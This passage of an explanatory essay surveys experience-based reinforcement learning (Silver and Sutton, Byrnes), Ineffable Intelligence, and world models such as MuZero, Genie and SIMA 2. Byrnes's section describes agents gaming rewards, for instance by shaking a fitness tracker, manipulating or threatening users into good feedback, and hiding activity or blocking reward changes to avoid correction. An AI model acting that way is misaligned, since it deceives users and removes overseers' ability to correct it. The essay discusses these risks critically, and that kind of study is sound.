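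The design partly answers the objections of Vamplew and colleagues, because a neural network can combine signals in more complicated ways than a weighted sum and can change as the user's priorities change. But the agent still receives a single number as its reward, and people still choose the goal, the sensors and the feedback.

### Can people correct a bad reward in time?

Silver and Sutton argue that this kind of correction could make agents safer. If an agent were rewarded for each paperclip it made, people would show concern as production became excessive, and the reward could change before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They also expect a continually learning agent to cope better than a fixed system with broken equipment or a pandemic, and to notice when its behaviour upsets people. They think the need for real experience might slow AI self-improvement, because drug trials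 and other physical experiments take time.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" concedes that learning from experience will increase some risks. Agents that act for long periods without supervision give people fewer chances to step in. Systems that depend less on human data and human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. The paper also mentions job losses and misuse, and says there is no guarantee that the reward will perfectly match what people want.

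In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2025) agrees that future AI may learn mainly by reinforcement learning but thinks the two-level reward would fail. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the agent can increase it by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. A more powerful agent could force the user to exercise. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward doesn't solve this, because the agent could threaten or manipulate the user into giving good feedback.

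In the fitness example, the upper level can only choose among rewards built from the signals it has. Byrnes argues that a clever method of choosing doesn't help if a powerful agent would do something dangerous to maximise whichever one it chooses. A large enough change in the weights might stop one trick and encourage another.

He accepts that developers can handle this today by watching for bad behaviour, switching the agent off, changing the reward and trying again. He expects that to stop working once agents can plan well enough to anticipate the correction. An agent that earns reward from paperclips will make fewer of them if people change its reward, so it has a reason to hide what it is doing or prevent the change. Silver and Sutton's paperclip example depends on the warning arriving in time and the agent being unable to interfere with it, which is much more plausible for a fitness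 app than for a system that can copy itself to other computers.

One reader replied to Byrnes that developers may have to solve reward gaming before they can build extremely capable agents, in which case a solution would exist by the time those agents did. Byrnes answered that ordinary corrections would probably fix much of the cheating in current models, so progress could continue without a solution that works for stronger agents. The disagreement depends on whether corrections that work on weak agents will still work on agents that can plan around them. Success with today's models is only limited evidence that they will.

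Byrnes also thinks that removing human data would remove a source of safety. Through pre-training, language models pick up much of their behaviour from people, including some ordinary kindness. An agent that learned only from rewards would lack this starting point, and he argues that it would be indifferent to people unless its reward made it care about them. He doesn't claim to know how to write that reward. Giving the agent shorter-term goals would reduce the danger, but it would also mean giving up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

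Silver has been more tentative in conversation than in the paper. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, he suggests that an agent could respond to signs of human distress, but adds "I don't want to claim that we have the answers" and calls for an enormous amount of research.

### Ineffable Intelligence and learning without pre-training

Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in its seed round, its first major round of investment. In April 2026, WIRED reported in *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* that Silver plans to build "superlearners", which would gain new abilities through trial and error and surpass human intelligence in many areas. Sequoia, a venture capital firm that invested in the company, gives a more radical description. Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the system will use no pre-training or imitation,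 and will discover everything from basic movement to major intellectual breakthroughs through its own experience.

That goes well beyond the 2025 paper, in which Silver and Sutton expected agents to learn "predominantly" from experience. They wanted to combine the discoveries of systems like AlphaZero with the wide range of abilities that language models get from human text. Even AlphaProof, their main example, started from human data. Leaving out pre-training would test the much stronger claim that an agent can acquire such a wide range of abilities without first learning from human data.

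In June 2026 Ineffable Intelligence chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). In September it named six more cofounders (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders,' hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*). Three of them, Wojciech Czarnecki, Junhyuk Oh and Chris Apps, had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, so they know from experience how badly an agent can do without human examples.

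More computing power would let an agent try more things, but the company would probably also need better ways to explore, or environments that reward small steps towards a difficult skill. An agent with no pre-training would also have to learn language, because a request such as "improve my fitness" would at first be a meaningless string of symbols to it. "Reward Is Enough" suggests that agents could learn language because communicating helps them to get reward, but an agent would need a great deal of contact with English speakers to learn English this way.

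## Demis Hassabis, world models and Genie

Hassabis agrees with Silver that text leaves out much of what an intelligent system needs to know, but he wants to add to language models instead of starting without them. One such addition is a world model, which learns to predict how an environment will change after an action. Google DeepMind's best-known example is Genie, which generates scenes that a person or an AI agent can move around in. Silver and Sutton also called for world models in their 2025 paper, but they wanted agents to learn mainly from their own experience, whereas Genie learns from recorded video.

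### What Hassabis says language models lack

In a December 2025 conversation transcribed in Versolexis' *The future of intelligence*, Hassabis told the broadcaster Hannah Fry that language models understood more about the world than he had expected. But he thought they were missing a lot about how things move and fit together in space, because people rarely write it down and some of it is hard to put into words.

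He gave another list in an Axios interview at about the same time. According to TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, he said current models can't keep learning after training or plan over long periods. He expected general AI to need one or two more breakthroughs as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. A world model could help with planning, which requires predicting the effects of actions. It would not solve continual learning by itself, because it can also stop learning when its training ends.

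In June 2026, Reed Albergotti of Semafor asked Demis Hassabis whether text-based models could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. In *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis Says Google’s Still Winning AI Talent* (2026), Hassabis answered that for full AGI "you need to be able to also understand the physical world around you", and gave robots and smart glasses as examples. He said that Google's video models, Omni and Veo, would eventually feed into its general-purpose foundation models, such as Gemini. So he expects models of the physical world to be combined with language models rather than replace them.

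Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI*, connects world models to scientific discovery. Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein test" of whether an AI could discover relativity given only the evidence available to Einstein. Albergotti thinks that today's models would probably fail, and that they may need a better understanding of the physical world to pass. Hassabis told him that "Imagination is a type of simulation", and Einstein imagined riding on trains that travel near the speed of light. But no camera has filmed such a train, so a model that predicts ordinary video well might still be little help with relativity.

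Later in *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis Says Google’s Still Winning AI Talent*, Hassabis used AlphaGo's tree search as an example of simulation. He also suggested that AI could learn to simulate systems that nobody can fully describe mathematically, such as economies. Unlike AlphaGo's search, which followed the exact rules of Go, a learned simulation can be wrong. How much its errors matter depends on what the agent uses it for.

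### How MuZero plans without the rules

MuZero, a DeepMind program that Silver helped to develop, used tree search like AlphaZero but had to learn its own substitute for the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) described it in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. It has three parts:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (\mathbf{p}^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$$

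The function $h$ turns what the program has observed, such as recent screen images, into a block of numbers $s^0$, called a hidden state. Given a hidden state and an action, $g$ predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. The function $f$ estimates the policy and value for each hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does for a real board position.

Suppose MuZero is playing a maze game and each step of delay reduces a reward's worth by 10%. For a step to the left, $g$ predicts no reward and $f$ estimates the next state's value at 5, so the move is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$. A step to the right collects a coin worth 1 but leads to a state valued at only 2, for a total of 2.8, so left looks better so far. To look further ahead, the search feeds each new hidden state back into $g$ with another action.

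In training, MuZero takes five consecutive actions from real play and runs them through $g$. It compares the predicted rewards with the real ones, the predicted values with the rewards that followed, and the predicted policies with the results of its searches. The training doesn't require the hidden state to resemble the screen, so MuZero can ignore clouds that drift behind the maze if they never affect the score.

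MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and set a record on a benchmark of 57 Atari games. In Go, its play kept improving when it had about a hundred times longer to search than in training, and it did as well as a search with a perfect simulator. Longer searches helped much less in the Atari games, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggested that the learned model might be less accurate for those games.

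MuZero used no human games. It still needed the real game to practise on, and it learned whether its predictions were right by playing.

### How the first Genie learned actions from video

Genie predicts images. At each step it takes the frames so far, $x_1$ to $x_t$, and an action $a_t$, and generates the next frame:

$$x_{t+1} \sim p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t, a_t)$$

If Genie's latest frame shows a corridor with a door on the left, and the player turns left, the next frame should show the door closer to the middle. Genie also has to generate the floor, the light and any clouds outside a window. It then adds the new frame to the history it uses for the next step. Unlike MuZero, Genie doesn't predict reward or value, so an agent that practises in its worlds needs another source of reward.

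Most videos don't come with a record of the buttons the player pressed, which makes it harder to train such a model. *Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to infer the actions from about 30,000 hours of internet videos of two-dimensional platform games.

The Genie researchers trained two networks together. The encoder received the earlier frames and the next one, and output one of eight codes. The decoder received only the earlier frames and the code, and had to reconstruct the next frame. Each code carries at most three bits of information, far too little to describe a picture, so it was most useful if it conveyed what the decoder couldn't predict from the earlier frames. Suppose a character is standing at the edge of a platform. In one video it jumps next, and in another it walks back. The earlier frames look the same, so the decoder can predict the next frame better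 if the encoder uses one code for jumping and another for walking back.

After training, the encoder was no longer needed because a player chose one of the eight codes instead, learning what each did by trying it. The method works best when the player's choices cause most of the unpredictable changes. In a crowded street, the codes might also have to capture what other people do.

Bruce and colleagues then used the encoder to label videos of an expert playing CoinRun, a game that was almost certainly not in the training videos, with codes for the inferred actions. A policy learned to imitate the expert by predicting these codes, and 200 examples with the true actions were enough to match codes to buttons. The policy scored as well as one trained on the true actions throughout. The inferred actions were therefore useful outside Genie, although this policy learned by imitation rather than by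 practising in a generated world.

### What Genie 3 and Genie 4 added

The first Genie produced about one small frame a second. Genie 2 could in theory run for up to 60 seconds but often went wrong much earlier, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state*. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) introduced a version that responds in real time at 24 frames a second. A user can walk around and type changes, such as a storm or a new character.

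| Model | Introduced | Resolution | Length of interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie | February 2024 | 160 × 90 | Memory of 16 frames |
| Genie 2 | December 2024 | 360p | Up to 60 seconds, often less |
| Genie 3 | August 2025 | 720p | A few minutes |
| Genie 4 | October 2026 | 720p | About a minute |

Long sessions are difficult because each frame depends on earlier ones, so mistakes build up. If there were a 1% chance each second that something changed when it shouldn't, the chance of at least one such mistake would be about 45% after a minute and 84% after three. Parker-Holder and Fruchter write that Genie 3 could remember details from up to a minute earlier. For example, trees beside a building stayed the same when the user looked away and back.

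In *Genie 4*, Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced the latest version of Genie, which has sound, better physics and more natural human movement, on October 27, 2026. Its resolution is 720p, according to Google's *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API* (2026). Gangwar (2026) writes in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* that a scene can stay consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as in Genie 3, but Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* puts continuous interaction at around a minute. Genie 3 users can now explore for three minutes, up from one, according to overfeed.news' *Google DeepMind releases Genie 4 world model to AI Ultra subscribers* (2026), so the older model may currently allow longer sessions.

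In Genie 4, objects and details can still change over time, especially after several complicated edits. Google DeepMind also lists interactions between several independent characters as an unsolved problem, and says the model doesn't reproduce real places with perfect accuracy.

Genie 4 builds on Gemini Omni, which helps it make things look and behave realistically. Gangwar explains that Gemini 3.8 Flash also guides Genie when a prompt involves a complex event. For example, if a user asks for a magician to make a peacock disappear, Gemini might divide the trick into covering the bird with a cloth, waving a wand and pulling the cloth away. It monitors the scene as Genie generates it, and changes the remaining steps if the user has the peacock fly off first.

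Tejas Kulkarni, a research director at Google, expects more of these "hybrid world models", in which Gemini writes code and text while Genie simulates the result, according to Slashdot's *Google's Genie 4 World Model Adds Audio, More Realistic Worlds* (2026). This is a forecast about Google's product by one of its own researchers, but it fits Hassabis's view that the two kinds of model will combine.

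### Can an agent learn something useful inside Genie?

When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced Genie 2, it said that a shortage of rich and varied training environments had held back the development of agents for more general settings. Genie could provide many more of these environments.

SIMA 2, which the company introduced in November 2025, is an agent for three-dimensional virtual worlds. It is built on Gemini and trained on recordings of people playing video games, and it controls a game through a virtual keyboard and mouse. It practises in worlds that Genie generates from prompts. Gemini sets a task, such as walking to a red tree. SIMA 2 chooses an action based on the current frame, Genie generates the next frame, and this repeats until the attempt ends. Gemini then scores the attempt, and SIMA 2 trains on its scored attempts.

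Google DeepMind reported that SIMA 2 could improve itself in Genie 3's worlds. But an agent can do better there by learning either a real skill or Genie's mistakes, so the most useful test would be in a world Genie did not generate. Parker-Holder and Fruchter had also put an earlier SIMA agent into Genie 3, but they gave no success rates and did not report whether practice there helped it elsewhere. The Genie 4 page still lists teaching new skills to agents like SIMA as a future application.

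Two experiments with other world models measured this kind of transfer directly. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a learned imitation of the video game Doom. Its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100. When the model's predictions had little randomness, the monsters in it mostly failed to shoot, and the agent averaged 2,086 in the model but only 193 in the real game, slightly worse than choosing actions at random. With more randomness, the agent scored 918 in the model and 1,092 in the game. Skills learned in a world model can therefore transfer to the real game, but a high score in the model is poor evidence that they have.

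In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) took on a much harder task: training an agent, Dreamer 4, to play Minecraft without practising in the game itself. Dreamer 4 first imitated human players, then used reinforcement learning inside a world model. In the real game, it did better than agents that had only imitated people. It also found diamonds, which takes a long sequence of steps, but in fewer than 1% of hour-long games.

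Dreamer 4 improved by trial and error, but its world model learned from about 2,500 hours of play by paid contractors. Genie also depends on human recordings, since people chose what to film and, in game videos, what to do. SIMA 2 depends on human demonstrations and on scores from Gemini, which itself learned mostly from human data. When agents train inside world models like these, human data is used mainly to build the environment instead of to give the agent examples.

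That could limit an agent most when it tries something new. AlphaGo's move 37 surprised experts, but the rules of Go determined exactly what position it led to. If an agent in Genie tries something people seldom do, there may be little video of what happens next for Genie to base its prediction on. The agent could then reject a good idea because the prediction was wrong, or learn a trick that works only in Genie. MuZero could correct such errors by playing the real game.

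### Realistic pictures and correct physics

In TechRadar's *Google says its new Genie 4 model is a 'key stepping stone'*, Eric Hal Schwartz objected that making convincing worlds does not prove that AI understands the real one. A viewer may not notice if a ball rolls 10% too fast, but a robot that has learned to catch it could miss.

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether video models learn physical laws. They trained models on simulated videos of moving balls, so they knew the correct motion in every case. The models predicted motion almost perfectly when the test resembled their training. In one experiment, models trained only on slow and fast balls were given the first frames of a ball moving at medium speed. They tended to make it slow or fast instead of keeping its speed the same. Larger models and more data did not fix such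 failures. This is good evidence that a model can produce accurate videos without having learned the general rule, although these models were much smaller than Genie 4 and were trained on far less varied data.

Hassabis accepts much of the objection. He told Fry that the versions of Veo and Genie at the time looked realistic at a casual glance but were not accurate enough to rely on for robotics. He said DeepMind was using game engines to build physics tests, much like school experiments with balls on ramps, to check whether the models followed Newton's laws. Genie 4 came out ten months later, and realistic demonstrations of it can't replace the results of such tests.

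Gemini's role in Genie 4 adds a difficulty. In Google DeepMind's robotics example, Gemini 4 Argon writes a plan for a task and passes each step to Genie as a caption. Genie is meant to show what its prompt describes. One of the company's example prompts has a robot arm drip liquid into a laboratory plate, "triggering tiny electric sparks", which a real pipette wouldn't normally do. Similarly, if a caption describes the robot picking up a cup, Genie may show it succeeding even if the real grip would slip. The earlier test with SIMA in Genie 3 avoided this problem because Genie received the agent's movements but not its goal.

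### Sutton's objection to simulated worlds

Sutton's objection would remain even if Genie's physics were much better. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed, his former student and the cofounder of his company Oak Lab, call synthetic data "a big mistake". Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so any model of the world will be an approximation that the agent has to keep updating.

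Suppose a delivery robot practises in a perfect copy of a city as it was last month. Since then, a new building site has blocked one street, and people have started to step in front of the robot because they know it will stop. The copy contains neither change, and the robot itself caused the second. More practice in the copy won't teach the robot about either change, but a day on the streets might.

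This is a strong argument against relying only on a fixed simulator, but a weaker one against simulation in general, since a robot could learn to balance and avoid walls in a generated city before it learns the rest in a real one. In 1990 Sutton himself proposed Dyna, in which an agent learns a model from real experience and also practises on the model's predictions. Dyna keeps correcting its model as new experience arrives, much as MuZero does.

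Hassabis lists continual learning among the things current AI lacks, so he and Sutton agree on part of the problem. They differ more on where to begin. Hassabis would start with models that have learned from human text and video, while Sutton wants the agent to build its knowledge from its own experience. Genie could fit either approach if agents tested in the real world what they had learned in Genie, and the results were used to update the model.
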